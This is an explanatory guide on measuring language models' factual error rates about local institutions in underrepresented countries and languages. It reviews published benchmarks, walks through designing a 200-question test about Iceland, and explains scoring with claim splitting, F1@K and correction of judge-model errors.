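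Adapting a model to a local language doesn't necessarily make its answers about the place more accurate. N-ATLaS, a small model that its developers trained further on Nigerian languages, answered only 15% of the Nigerian questions correctly in English. Its accuracy was lowest in Igbo, at 6%, even though it had received as many practice examples in Igbo as in Hausa and its developers' reviewers rated its Igbo above its Yorùbá. Fluent local wording is therefore no reason to check an answer less carefully. Training on much more text in a language can help. Almeida and colleagues found that further training on Portuguese text improved an English-trained model's performance on general Portuguese tests more than further training on English did. Because the tests were general, the gain may not extend to facts about Brazil or Portugal.

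Whether language or missing knowledge is the bigger obstacle also depends on the kind of fact. Afolabi and colleagues discuss a study of everyday culture in Africa, which found that language was the bigger obstacle. In their own tests, which asked questions in English about all 54 African countries, the best model answered 96% correctly on culture and 98% on politics, but only 26% on statistics. In another study they cite, models answered 56.8% of descriptive questions about US counties correctly, but fewer than 15.5% of numerical ones. Fees, deadlines and section numbers are probably more like statistics, so they deserve more of a checker's time than the name of a country's president.

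NaijaFacts counts refusals as incorrect, so an accuracy of 20% does not mean that 80% of the answers contained a false claim. A single survey report supplied 81 of the 100 Nigerian reference answers, so a model's score depends heavily on whether its training text included that report. Claude Opus 5, one of the tested models, judged all the models' answers, including its own.

### Wealth and web presence

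Broader comparisons often find more errors about poorer countries. WorldBench, a 2024 test by Moayeri and colleagues, tested models on World Bank statistics for different countries. According to the summary in *BRoverbs* (2025), a paper on Portuguese proverbs, error rates were notably higher for lower-income countries, particularly in Sub-Saharan Africa. The models tested are now outdated, and this kind of comparison can't show that income causes the errors. Poorer countries may also have fewer web pages about them or publish less in English, and any of these differences could produce the same pattern.

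Researchers often attribute these differences to how much a place appears on the web. Almeida and colleagues cite an audit which found that, on average, less than 0.2% of the material in training datasets came from South America, and they think this is a likely reason for the gaps in models' knowledge of the region. But *ListQA* (2026), which tests whether models can produce complete lists of facts, found that scores were highest for South America, North America and Europe, and lowest for Africa and Asia. If the amount of regional text explained everything, South America should not be near the top. However, North America accounted for 78% of the questions, so the scores for the other continents are based on far fewer.

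The city test by Wang and colleagues shows how untidy the evidence can be. They first tested models on Beijing, London and New York, then added Cairo, Kabul and Sucre, in Bolivia, as underrepresented places. They conclude that models do worse on the second group. They list seven models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, for all six cities, and the table averages those models' overall scores.

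| City | Average score | Score from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 46.2% | 34.4% |
| Sucre | 42.3% | 34.7% |
| Beijing | 42.1% | 35.5% |
| Kabul | 40.5% | 33.6% |
| Cairo | 40.3% | 36.9% |
| London | 39.6% | 36.9% |

Models score clearly highest on New York, but London comes last and Sucre is level with Beijing. London's output per person is more than 60 times Kabul's, by the paper's figures, so wealth does not predict these scores. This may be partly because the questions came from map data for each city and had different wrong options, which could have made some cities' questions harder than others'. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and most of the scores are not far above guessing. The results support the claim that models do better on New York, but not a general rule about rich and poor cities.

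NaijaFacts is a fairer comparison because the questions are the same for every country. It argues that online prominence can't explain the Nigerian gap, since models scored the same on the United States and the United Kingdom even though the United States is far more prominent online. But both countries are very well documented, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when there is little text about a country. Web presence remains a plausible cause because Kandpal and colleagues showed that deleting training documents reduces accuracy. No one has yet tested this for local institutions by adding or removing text about one country and measuring the errors about that country.

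Web presence is also an imperfect predictor of how language affects accuracy. In NaijaFacts, average accuracy was highest in English, followed by Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. Pidgin has only about 1,600 Wikipedia articles, the fewest of the five, but accuracy on the Nigerian questions was less than 3 points lower in Pidgin than in English, probably because the two languages are similar. A checker judging the risk for a language should therefore consider its similarity to a well-documented one as well as the amount of text available in it.

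Geography can also affect how well models check facts. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) reports that every model tested was better at fact-checking statements from the Global North, such as North America, than from the Global South, such as Africa. Using a second model to check the first is therefore least reliable where errors are likely to be most frequent, so checking against the official record matters most in those places.

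### Whether the gap narrows as models improve

In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues estimated from the BLOOM models that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to answer questions about rare facts competitively. That estimate is a poor guide now because they assumed that only model size would change. Newer models are more accurate about some local facts, such as which sections of Thai law exist.

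For the Nigerian statistics, though, stronger models did not have a smaller gap. The three best models tested in NaijaFacts were GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, although companies had released stronger ones by the time it appeared in November 2026. In English, these three answered 66% to 79% of the British and American questions correctly but 28% or 29% of the Nigerian ones, a gap of at least 37 points, compared with an average of 30 for all eight models. The stronger models had learned more about all three countries, but the gain was larger for the two already well covered. *ListQA* also found that its gap between continents persisted across model families and sizes.

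The language gap looks smaller in stronger models. On the Nigerian questions, the three best models lost between 14% and 35% of their English accuracy when asked in Yorùbá, while Qwen3, Kimi K2.5 and Mistral Large 3 lost between 67% and 88%. GPT-5.6's accuracy fell from 28% in English to 22% in Yorùbá, and Mistral Large 3's fell from 17% to 2%.

These studies compare different models at about the same time. None of them puts the same local questions to successive versions of one model, which would be a better test. Until one does, anyone who switches to a stronger model can expect the language of the question to matter less, but should check exact local figures as carefully as before.

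## Building a test for one place

Published tests cover few places and rarely ask about institutions, so anyone who wants to know how often a model is wrong about Icelandic universities will probably have to write their own test. The tester has to decide whose questions to ask, which institutions to include, and who writes and checks the answers, and these choices determine what the error rate means.

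### Three tests of local knowledge

For *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) collected 500 questions in each of 31 languages. They started from the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages in each language and dropped topics that raters considered globally known. Native speakers then wrote questions that each had one short answer.

For *CUS-QA*, Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers for facts that are well known in Czechia, Slovakia or Ukraine but little known abroad. The 3,904 questions are open-ended rather than multiple-choice, and about a quarter concern photographs.

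*Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (Guo, Wakaki and colleagues, 2026) includes a guideline for writing questions that usually only residents of a city or region can answer. One example is what a small white room at Peking University is used for. The paper's test has 313 such questions and another 462 about foreign cultures, in Chinese, Hindi and Spanish.

| Test | Who wrote the questions | How others checked them | Share of correct answers |
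|---|---|---|---|
| Hupkes and Bogoychev | Native speakers of each language | Separate reviewers, then two people who answered each question | Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o (2024): 34% on average |
| Libovický and colleagues | 26 students raised in the three countries | The researchers read every question and discarded 22% | GPT-5 (August 2025), text questions in the local language: Czechia 83%, Slovakia 73%, Ukraine 73% |
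| Guo and colleagues | University-level students, for their own region | A second person checked each question | Small models of 2024 and 2025: Gemma 3 4B 15%, Qwen2.5 1.5B 6%, Llama 3.2 1B 3% |

These percentages aren't comparable. The 34% counts only answers that match a reference answer word for word, and Guo and colleagues left out questions that models or search engines could easily answer. Even within one test, a lower score for one country may only mean that its questions were harder. Tagalog had the second-highest average in the 31-language test, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that its writers asked simpler questions.

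None of the three tests is mainly about institutions. In the test by Libovický and colleagues, only 5% of the Czech text questions are about politics, compared with 39% about geography. A model that scores well on it may answer correctly about a country's rivers and singers but not about its permit rules.

### Whose questions, and about which institutions

A tester should first decide whose questions the test represents, because residents and newcomers ask about different things. Libovický and colleagues suggested choosing facts that at least 10,000 people would know. Ten thousand people is about one Czech in a thousand, but one Icelander in forty and more than the whole population of St Helena, so the threshold has to suit the size of the place. The threshold also selects facts that residents know, which may not be the ones a newcomer needs.

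Daitx and Amar came closer to newcomers' needs by using questions that came up in a company's work advising international students. Such a collection leaves out the questions of people who never contact an adviser. A tester can add questions from a university's international office, a tenants' union or a local forum.

Users mostly ask about large institutions, because more people deal with them. To include small ones, a tester can take topics from users' questions and institutions from an official register. If students often ask about late registration fees, the test should include a question about the late fee at every university on the register.

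Wikipedia is a poor substitute for a register. Selecting its most visited pages favours famous subjects. Libovický and colleagues offered writers randomly chosen pages but let them follow links to others. Only 25% to 33% of the text questions came from the pages first offered, so the writers mostly chose their own subjects.

If a test asks the same number of questions about each university, its overall error rate counts every university equally, however many students it has. Suppose one university has 80% of a country's students and four others have 5% each. If a model gets 10% of the questions about the large university wrong and 40% of those about each small one, its error rate is 34% across universities but 16% when weighted by students. Both figures are useful, but the report on the test has to state which one it gives.

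A comparison between countries needs the same questions for every country, as in the place-free legal scenarios for Los Angeles, London and Sydney. A test for one country can instead ask about things that exist only there.

### Local questions instead of translated ones

Translating an English test is cheaper than writing a new one, but the translated test doesn't measure quite the same thing. Hupkes and Bogoychev compared translated English questions with locally written ones and found that scores in a single language differed by up to 22 percentage points. The translated questions were easier in some languages and harder in others. Averaged over all languages, the ranking of the 11 models stayed the same. They concluded that translated questions may be good enough for comparing models, but not for judging how well a model does in a particular language.

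Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, found that models can rank differently when the questions are about one country. They compared 29 models' scores on machine translations of MMLU, a widely used English multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, with the same models' scores on seven sets of locally created questions in Estonian, Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Lithuanian.

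Strong models tend to do well on every test, so similar rankings don't prove that two tests measure the same thing. The researchers therefore first predicted each model's local score from its size and its reading comprehension in the language. They then added the translated score to see whether the prediction improved, and gave each comparison one of three labels:

- Robust: the improvement is statistically significant, and remains clear when the researchers resample the models or leave out any one model family.
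- Marginal: the improvement is significant with all 29 models, but fails at least one of those further checks.
- Null: the improvement is not significant, and the estimated effect could be zero.

| Local questions | Agreement between rankings (1 = identical) | Extra variation explained by the translated score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | 12.8 points | Robust |
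| Lithuanian exam questions | 0.87 | 7.6 points | Robust |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | 4.1 points | Robust |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 2.4 points | Robust |
| Estonian exam questions from another collection | 0.72 | 5.9 points | Marginal |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.82 | 0.9 points | Marginal |
| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 3.5 points | Null |

The labels describe how strong the evidence is, not how large the effect is, so the Swedish facts can have a larger figure than the Danish tests but a weaker label.

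The Danish tests are the closest to questions about local institutions, and the translated score added almost nothing to the prediction for them. The weak relationship for Swedish facts is harder to interpret. Those were the only open-ended questions, so it could come from the local content, the open format or both. Translating a test can't add Icelandic rules that the original lacked, so a test of Icelandic institutions needs its own questions.

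Each writer should write the question in both the local language and English, because it is hard to predict which will get better answers. English was clearly better for the Nigerian statistics. On the Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian text questions, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did 1 to 6 points better in the local language, while Llama 3.3 70B did up to 3 points better in English.

### Reference answers with a source and a date

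A question needs enough detail to have only one correct answer. "What is the registration fee at the University of Akureyri?" has at least three correct answers for 2026–27, because late registration and a spring start change the amount. A better version is "What registration fee does the University of Akureyri charge a student who starts in autumn 2026 and registers on time?"

The guideline by Guo and colleagues requires answers that don't change over time, which would exclude most fees and deadlines. A test can include them if each question states the year, because the correct answer to a question about the autumn 2026 fee will still be correct in 2028.

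The guideline's record sheet is a good starting point. Writers enter each question and answer in both languages, along with what a search engine and one model returned. For local institutions, the sheet also needs:

- the official record that settles the answer, with a saved copy
- the date of the check and the date when the answer may change
- other acceptable wordings of the answer
- the role of each person who wrote or checked it

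The search results show which questions are hard to answer from the web, but they should not be used to choose which questions stay in the test. A set that keeps only the questions models get wrong will exaggerate the error rate.

A model can draft questions quickly, but may introduce its own errors into the test. Bang and colleagues had a model write questions and reference answers from Wikipedia pages, and found that 2.8% of the reference answers in a sample were wrong. That error rate would matter a lot when testing a model that is wrong only 5% of the time. For *PS-HalluBench* (2026), a test about power systems, researchers wrote all 200 questions by hand to keep out a model's assumptions. Two of the researchers prepared the reference answers independently, then compared them.

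### Questions about things that do not exist

Questions about real programmes and rules can't show whether a model also describes invented ones, so the test needs some questions with a false premise, such as a request for the entry requirements of a programme that the university does not offer. The correct response is to tell the user that the programme does not exist, or at least to abstain.

The question should assume that the programme exists. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models often recognise that a term is invented when asked whether it exists, but describe it when the question assumes it does. Models also invented more when asked about a term's origin or use than about a date or place. By analogy, "What do students learn on this programme?" may be a harder test than "When did it start?"

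Invented names made from real parts are probably the most useful. Bang and colleagues made some names by recombining words from the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. For others, two models invented businesses, events and products, and a third combined their suggestions. GPT-4o (August 2024) treated 66% of the recombined names as real, but only 19% of the model-made ones. The two sets also covered different subjects, so the method may not explain the whole gap. Still, invented degree programmes tend to look like recombined real names.

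The false part also has to be plausible. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) altered facts from the Czech and Slovak questions by swapping names, places and dates at random. One altered fact dated the Battle of White Mountain, fought in 1620, to 2013. Llama 4 Scout restored the real year even though it was told to keep every value. A local writer can make a more plausible error by borrowing a rule from a neighbouring country or a programme from another university, which also tests for transfer errors.

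If the test includes an invented institution, a complete official list should confirm that it does not exist. Another model can't do this reliably. When Kochelka and colleagues asked nine open-weight models to sort statements into true, altered and fictional, they were right 33% to 54% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing.

Each false-premise question also needs an answerable counterpart, because a model that refuses everything would get every false-premise question right. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on users' own devices with 110 false-premise questions and 150 answerable ones. The model invented answers to 69% of the false-premise questions and wrongly refused 0.7% of the answerable ones. A tester should report both figures and start a new conversation for each question, so that one false premise doesn't make the model more likely to challenge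 the next question.

### Local experts and what they disagree about

A local expert needs to know the particular institution, and having grown up in the country is not enough. The students who wrote the Slovak and Ukrainian questions for Libovický and colleagues were living in Czechia. They could write good questions about rivers and singers, but might not know what an office in Lviv requires today. An admissions officer is a better judge of a deadline, and a local lawyer is a better judge of a tenancy rule. Asking both staff and recent applicants helps establish what happens in practice, because staff may describe the rule without mentioning exceptions that applicants remember.

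A second local person should answer each question without seeing the reference answer. Reviewers who see the answer tend to read the question as the writer meant it and can miss a second meaning. The second person may look things up in official records but shouldn't use a language model. Hupkes and Bogoychev had two people do this, and dropped a question if either thought the original answer was wrong or gave a different answer because the question was ambiguous.

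Dropping every disputed question makes a test cleaner, but can also remove the places where practice really varies. The tester should first find out why the two answers differ:

| Reason for the disagreement | What to do |
|---|---|
| One person is wrong | Correct the answer from the official record |
| The question has two meanings | Rewrite it and ask again |
| Offices do different things | Name the office in the question, or accept only answers that mention the variation |
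| The practice changed | Add a date to the question |
| No one can settle it | Leave it out of the main error rate and list it separately |

Some reference answers will remain disputed. Thellmann and colleagues asked three native speakers what kind of knowledge, such as regional or cultural, each of 500 questions required. All three gave different answers on 23 questions, 13 of them in Lithuanian. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the same task was 83.9% when the researchers left out these 23 questions and 80.0% when they counted them all as errors. A tester can also report both figures, so that readers can see how much the disputed answers affect the score.

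A question set built from web pages also leaves out facts that aren't online. Libovický and colleagues acknowledge that relying on Wikipedia may favour formal, institutional knowledge. Official websites have a similar bias because they publish rules but seldom explain how staff apply them. A small office may give its requirements only by phone or on a notice at the counter. Models probably do worse on such facts, so a web-based test is likely to underestimate the error rate.

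The only way to include these facts is to ask people. Guo and colleagues encourage this in their guideline by telling writers to think about what outsiders often misunderstand. For an unwritten practice, the reference is a dated note recording who confirmed it and that person's role.

### Private questions and renewal

If the questions and answers are public, a later model may learn them in training. Hupkes and Bogoychev published half of their questions and kept the other half private. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 difficult academic questions, also has a private set for detecting whether models have learned the published one.

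This method can detect leaks only if the two halves are equally difficult. In the 31-language test, the private half comes from less visited Wikipedia pages, and models averaged 21% on it compared with 24% on the public half. That gap reflects the choice of pages, so it isn't evidence of a leak. A tester who wants to detect leaks should instead split the questions at random within each subject.

Libovický and colleagues publish their test questions without the answers. Withholding answers gives less protection to a test about institutions, because anyone can look them up on official websites. Publishing false-premise questions is a particular risk, because a search-assisted model may later retrieve a list of invented programmes and treat the programmes as real.

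Every question needs a renewal date. For Akureyri's fee, the start of February would be sensible, because the council made its last decision on 29 January. Questions that name a past year can stay in the test for comparing models over time, but users will want to know about the current year, so the tester should add a current version of each and report its results separately.

### A plan for 200 questions on Iceland

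The plan below is an example and has no results yet. Most of its questions are about universities and rules, where official records can settle the answers.

| Subject | Real | Non-existent | How to choose the institutions | What settles the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 50 | 20 | The same number of questions for each university | Catalogues and fee regulations |
| Rules | 46 | 14 | Topics from advice services, at offices across the country | Statutes, regulations and the deciding office's decisions |
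| Religious status | 24 | 6 | A random draw from the official register, large and small groups alike | The statute and the register |
| Practice | 40 | 0 | Offices in Reykjavík and in smaller towns | Dated statements from staff and recent users |

Each of the 40 questions about something non-existent has a real counterpart in the same subject. The practice group has no invented items because there is no complete list of what offices do. Questions about religious status must specify the kind, such as registration or state funding. Thirty questions are enough to reveal typical errors in this group, but too few to measure the error rate precisely.

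The tester should draft about 250 questions to end up with 200. Libovický and colleagues kept 84% of their text questions, and blind answering will probably remove a few more. The tester should keep a random half of each group private, with each false question in the same half as its counterpart.

The three drafts below, also written for illustration, have faults that a reviewer should catch. The first is for the universities group:

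> What grades do I need for the English-taught bachelor's programme in Polar Law at the University of Akureyri?

The draft reference answer is that no such programme exists, and the record is the university's list of programmes taught in English. The list settles that point, but a model might reply that the bachelor's programme exists and is taught in Icelandic. The reviewer can't check that claim against the list and should ask for the full catalogue as a second record. The reference answer should also state that giving the master's requirements is wrong unless the model explains that there is no such bachelor's programme.

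The second draft is for the rules group:

> Do foreign students pay tuition in Iceland?

The draft reference answer is "not yet", based on the act on public universities and the universities' plan to start charging in autumn 2027. A model could guess the answer to a yes-or-no question, and this answer will soon be out of date. The question also covers private universities, to which the act does not apply, and students from the EEA, who do not face the new charge. A better version would be "When do Iceland's public universities start charging tuition to students from outside the EEA?" The act covers only certain foreign students, so the reference answer should list the exceptions.

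The third draft is for the practice group:

> Will the University of Akureyri accept my documents for Polar Law if they arrive late?

The draft reference answer is "no", based on the university's published cut-off of 15 March for non-EEA applicants. The cut-off is a rule, but the question is about what staff do. The question also doesn't specify the applicant's nationality or whether "late" means after the application deadline of 1 March or after 15 March.

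The reviewer should split a question about an admissions deadline in two if it covers both the published rule and exceptions to it. The first question is when a non-EEA applicant's documents must arrive, and the reviewer can find the date on the website. The second is whether the office made exceptions in the last intake, and the reviewer needs to ask admissions staff and several applicants. If their answers disagree, the reviewer moves the second question to a separate list of questions without an agreed answer. A model that answers the second question by giving the published rule and advising the applicant to contact the office has not made a factual error.

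## Judging the answers and computing an error rate

The standard way to compute an error rate from a model's test answers is to set aside the abstentions, split each remaining answer into claims and compare every claim with the reference answer. A person can do this by hand, but large tests usually use a judge model, whose mistakes then become part of the error rate.

### Splitting an answer into claims

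A single sentence often contains both true and false claims. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found both in 40% of ChatGPT's sentences and proposed scoring each claim separately. They asked three systems for short biographies of 183 people. A model first split the biographies into claims, freelancers revised the split, and a second group checked each claim against the English Wikipedia. A system's FActScore is the share of an answer's claims that Wikipedia supports, averaged over all answers except abstentions.

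The method assumes that whether the source supports a claim is beyond dispute, that all claims matter equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps these assumptions. They are reasonable for biographies but often wrong for local institutions. For example, the University of Akureyri's website gave two different registration fees in 2026, and a wrong deadline does more harm than a wrong street address. The tester should therefore decide which record to treat as correct before judging any answers, and report errors about fees, deadlines and eligibility both separately and in the total.

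Perplexity, which searched the web, had a FActScore of 71.5%, compared with 58.3% for ChatGPT. These 2023 systems are long outdated, but Perplexity's score shows why subtracting a FActScore from 100% doesn't give the share of false claims. The subtraction gives 28.5%, but the published counts imply that only about 12% of Perplexity's claims were relevant and unsupported. The freelancers marked another 16% as irrelevant, often because Perplexity had copied unrelated search results, and these lowered the score too. An "unsupported" label doesn't always mean that a claim is false, either. When the researchers reviewed 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims, they found that the freelancers had mislabeled three.

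Claims near the end of an answer were wrong more often than those near the start, so a tester who judges only the first few will underestimate the error rate.

How a tester splits an answer into claims also affects the error rate. "Non-EEA students must apply for Polar Law by 1 April" is one false claim if left whole, but if a tester splits it into "Polar Law has an application deadline", "the deadline applies to non-EEA students" and "the deadline is 1 April", one claim in three is false. Testers should use the same splitting rule for every model and place, and should keep a condition such as "for non-EEA students" with the fact it limits.

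### Scoring one answer

A score that counts only the share of supported claims rewards very short answers, because an answer that states one safe fact gets 100%. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) also measures how much of the expected information an answer contains. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) uses SAFE's scoring for questions about British public services. SAFE checks claims with a search engine, but the benchmark uses fixed reference answers because only the government's website, GOV.UK, is authoritative on these questions and a web search can return old or false pages.

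The scoring has three parts, in which K is the number of facts in the reference answer:

- Precision is the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims in the answer.
- Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, with a maximum of 1.
- F1@K combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The answer in this example is invented. A student from outside the EEA asks how to apply for Polar Law at the University of Akureyri. The reference answer has five facts: the teaching language is English, the deadline is 1 March, documents must arrive by 15 March, the application fee is EUR 50, and the programme admits students every other year.

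| Claim in the invented answer | Does the reference support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| The teaching language is English | Yes | Yes |
| The deadline is 1 March | Yes | Yes |
| Documents must arrive by 15 March | Yes | Yes |
| The application fee is EUR 50 | Yes | Yes |
| The university is in northern Iceland | No | Yes |
| Non-EEA students need a residence permit | No | Yes |
| The Directorate of Immigration decides on the permit | No | Yes |
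| The programme admits students every year | No | No |

The reference supports four of the eight claims, so precision is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. Recall is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, and F1@K is 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 1.3 = 0.62. But only one of the eight claims is false, an error rate of 12.5%. None of the three scores shows this, because a true claim that the reference doesn't mention affects them in the same way as a false one. To compute an error rate, a tester needs a third label, "not covered", and has to check the claims with that label against the official record.

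The tester also has to decide how to combine the results from different answers. Suppose one answer has one false claim out of two and another has one out of 18. The average of the two error rates is 28%, but only 10% of all the claims are false. FActScore averages over answers. Either figure is acceptable if the tester says which it is.

The share of answers with at least one false claim is also worth reporting, because users read whole answers. If 5% of claims are false and the errors are independent, about a third of answers with eight claims contain at least one false claim.

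### What the CitizenQuery scores can show

CitizenQuery, which appeared in February 2026, has 22,066 pairs of questions and reference answers based on 2,781 pages of GOV.UK. Majithia and colleagues tested seven models on 7,355 of the questions and four ChatGPT models on 500. Without examples in the prompt, mean F1@K ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models have since replaced most of these 11 models.

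The averages don't show how much the scores varied between answers. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median of 0.96 but a mean of 0.81, so the weaker half of its answers must have averaged between 0.62 and 0.66. Someone asking about benefits or tax can't tell which half an answer belongs to.

The model Qwen 2.5 72B wrote the reference answers, and the scoring treats each one as a perfect statement of the official text. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs, but the paper reports no error rate from that review. One of the published examples, about help with paying an employee's tax refund, gives the processing time as "within 3 weeks, but it can take up to 10 days". A model that described the process correctly could lose points for disagreeing with this.

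Another weakness is the judge, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that split the answers into claims and judged them. It was also one of the 11 models tested and came third, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash and ChatGPT 5.2. The paper warns that it may have favoured its own answers. The researchers compared 100 outputs from the various steps with human judgement and found only minor differences in the judging of claims, but they give no figure for agreement.

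The scores also look too high for such long answers. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 made 16.6 more claims than the reference had facts, and the other models made between 5.4 and 14.2 more. Since recall can't exceed 1, a mean F1@K of 0.87 requires an average precision of at least 0.77. For a reference with ten facts, Claude's answer would have about 27 claims, and those ten facts would have to support about 21 of them.

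That seems unlikely for reference answers that average 499 characters. Either the answers repeated themselves, which the paper reports for Claude, or the judge accepted claims that aren't in the reference. This is an inference from the published averages, not a finding of the paper, and only the individual judgements could confirm it. Until someone checks them, the scores are weak evidence of how often these models are right about British public services.

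Adding three sample answers to the prompt made six of the models less wordy, and five of those six then scored lower. The Open Data Institute, whose staff led the study, concludes in its summary that models sometimes get more things wrong when they say less. This doesn't follow from the scores, because F1@K also falls when a shorter answer leaves out facts from the reference.

### Abstentions and answer rates

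CitizenQuery uses a small classifier to find abstentions. If an answer corrects a false assumption without answering the question, the classifier counts it as an abstention. That would be a mistake in a test with invented programmes, where such a correction is the right answer.

The classifier also mislabeled about one valid answer in 150 (0.7%) as an abstention. Without examples in the prompt, the models' abstention rates ranged from 0% to 1.4%, and only the highest, Kimi K2's, was clearly above that error rate. These models almost never declined to answer, but the small differences between their rates mean little.

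The share of questions a model answers does not measure its accuracy. Hung (2026), in *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance*, asked Llama-3 8B for eight statistics about AI, such as private investment and patents, in 213 countries and territories. Of the 1,704 replies, 11.4% gave a number or fact and 44.0% stated that the model had no data. Most of the rest discussed the country in general terms. Hung labels the 11.4% "factual" and calls the percentage of such replies for each country its "knowledge rate", but states that nobody had yet verified the numbers.

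The model's figures are doubtful because the questions asked for 2025 values and Meta released Llama 3 in 2024, so the model can't have learned the final values. For most of these questions, the best possible reply was that it had no data. The 20 countries with the highest "knowledge rates" include Laos, Angola and Madagascar as well as Australia and Spain, and Angola is also among the 30 countries with the most refusals. If the numbers were guesses, a high "knowledge rate" means that the model produced more made-up figures about that country. The audit therefore measures how often the model gives a number for each country, which can't show where it has more knowledge.

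### How well models judge claims

A judge model can compare a claim with a reference answer or rely on its own memory. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, tested the second approach. They gave five models 61,514 claims that professional fact-checkers had rated, in 30 languages, and asked them to label each one "true", "false" or "no verdict".

GPT-4o was right about 73% of the claims it classified, the highest share of any model, but it gave no verdict on 43% of all the claims, so it was right about only 42% of the total. GPT-3.5 was right about 69% of the claims it classified, but it classified more of them and was right about 58% of the total. GPT-3.5 therefore looks better than GPT-4o if the tester counts missing verdicts as errors, but worse if the tester excludes them.

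All five models were less accurate on claims worded as facts than on claims worded as opinions. GPT-4o, for example, scored 65% on the factual claims and 79% on the opinions. Claims about fees, laws and deadlines are nearly all worded as facts. Error rates also differed widely by language. GPT-3.5 misjudged 50% of the Serbian claims and 46% of the Arabic ones, but only 17% of the German and 13% of the Dutch. Each language had its own set of claims, so language may not explain the whole gap. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are probably more accurate. Even so, a tester can avoid much of the problem by giving the judge the reference answer.

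A judge with a reference still has to understand the language, and a tester can easily overestimate how well it does. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, trained a model to mark false passages in an answer using the relevant Wikipedia article. GPT-4 had inserted errors into test answers and labelled them. In German, the detector scored 89.5 out of 100 on a combination of precision and recall when measured against GPT-4's labels, but only 65.0 against human labels. Scores dropped similarly in the other four languages with human labels.

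This matters because the study found no link between a language's error rate and the amount of digital text in that language, which seems to contradict the Nigerian results in *NaijaFacts*. The researchers corrected their rates for the detector's mistakes, but they had human labels only for Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. For the other 25 languages, the correction relied on GPT-4's labels. If the detector missed more real errors in lower-resource languages, this correction might not reveal it.

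A judge can also mark correct answers as wrong. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) found higher error rates in Danish and especially Icelandic than in English and German, but warns that its classifier may raise more false alarms in lower-resource languages. The measured gap between two languages can therefore be too large or too small, and the only way to find out is to have people judge a sample of answers in each language.

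### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge's sensitivity is the share of false claims it flags as false, and its specificity is the share of true claims it accepts. The table shows two places, each with 1,000 claims and a judge with a specificity of 95%. The judge's sensitivity is lower in place B, where it is less proficient in the language.

| | Place A | Place B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 160 | 240 |
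| False claims that the judge flags | 128 (80%) | 132 (55%) |
| True claims | 840 | 760 |
| True claims that the judge flags by mistake | 42 (5%) | 38 (5%) |
| Total flagged | 170 (17%) | 170 (17%) |

The judge reports an error rate of 17% for both places, although the true rate is 16% in one and 24% in the other. If the tester knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 recovers the true rate:

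> true error rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For place A, this gives (0.17 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.12 ÷ 0.75 = 16%. For place B, the same 0.12 divided by 0.50 gives 24%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to judge models. The paper measures accuracy instead of errors, so its "sensitivity" is what the table calls specificity, and the reverse. It also shows whether an uncorrected score will be too high or too low. A judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones overstates a model's accuracy if the true figure is below 75%, and understates it if the true figure is above 75%. Such a judge also makes a true ten-point gap between two models look like six points.

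To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people and the model have to judge the same sample of claims. The sample can contain a larger share of false claims than the test does, provided the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. This is useful when errors are rare, because a random sample would contain too few false claims to measure sensitivity. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten true and ten false examples, then collecting more of whichever kind adds most to the uncertainty.

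A small hand-judged sample makes the correction unreliable. If the 55% sensitivity in place B came from only 40 false claims, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 40% to 70%, and the corrected error rate from 34% down to 18%. Judging more claims with the model wouldn't narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from the hand-judged sample.

The correction can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which measures how often models recommend items missing from a catalogue, estimated specificity for its film catalogue from only three examples, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies another problem, which arises when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. The formula then divides by a number close to zero, so small changes in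 the sample cause large changes in the result. A judge with scores this low is hardly better than guessing, and the tester should replace it.

The formula corrects the overall rate but not the individual judgements. In the recommendation study, the judge made 24 mistakes, eight in one direction and 16 in the other. These partly cancelled out, so the overall rate was only four points off. A published list of a model's "errors" therefore needs checking item by item, even if the overall rate is about right.

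The people who label the sample shouldn't see the judge's verdicts. The labeling form in the recommendation study showed them, and the paper acknowledges that this may have biased the human labels towards the judge's.

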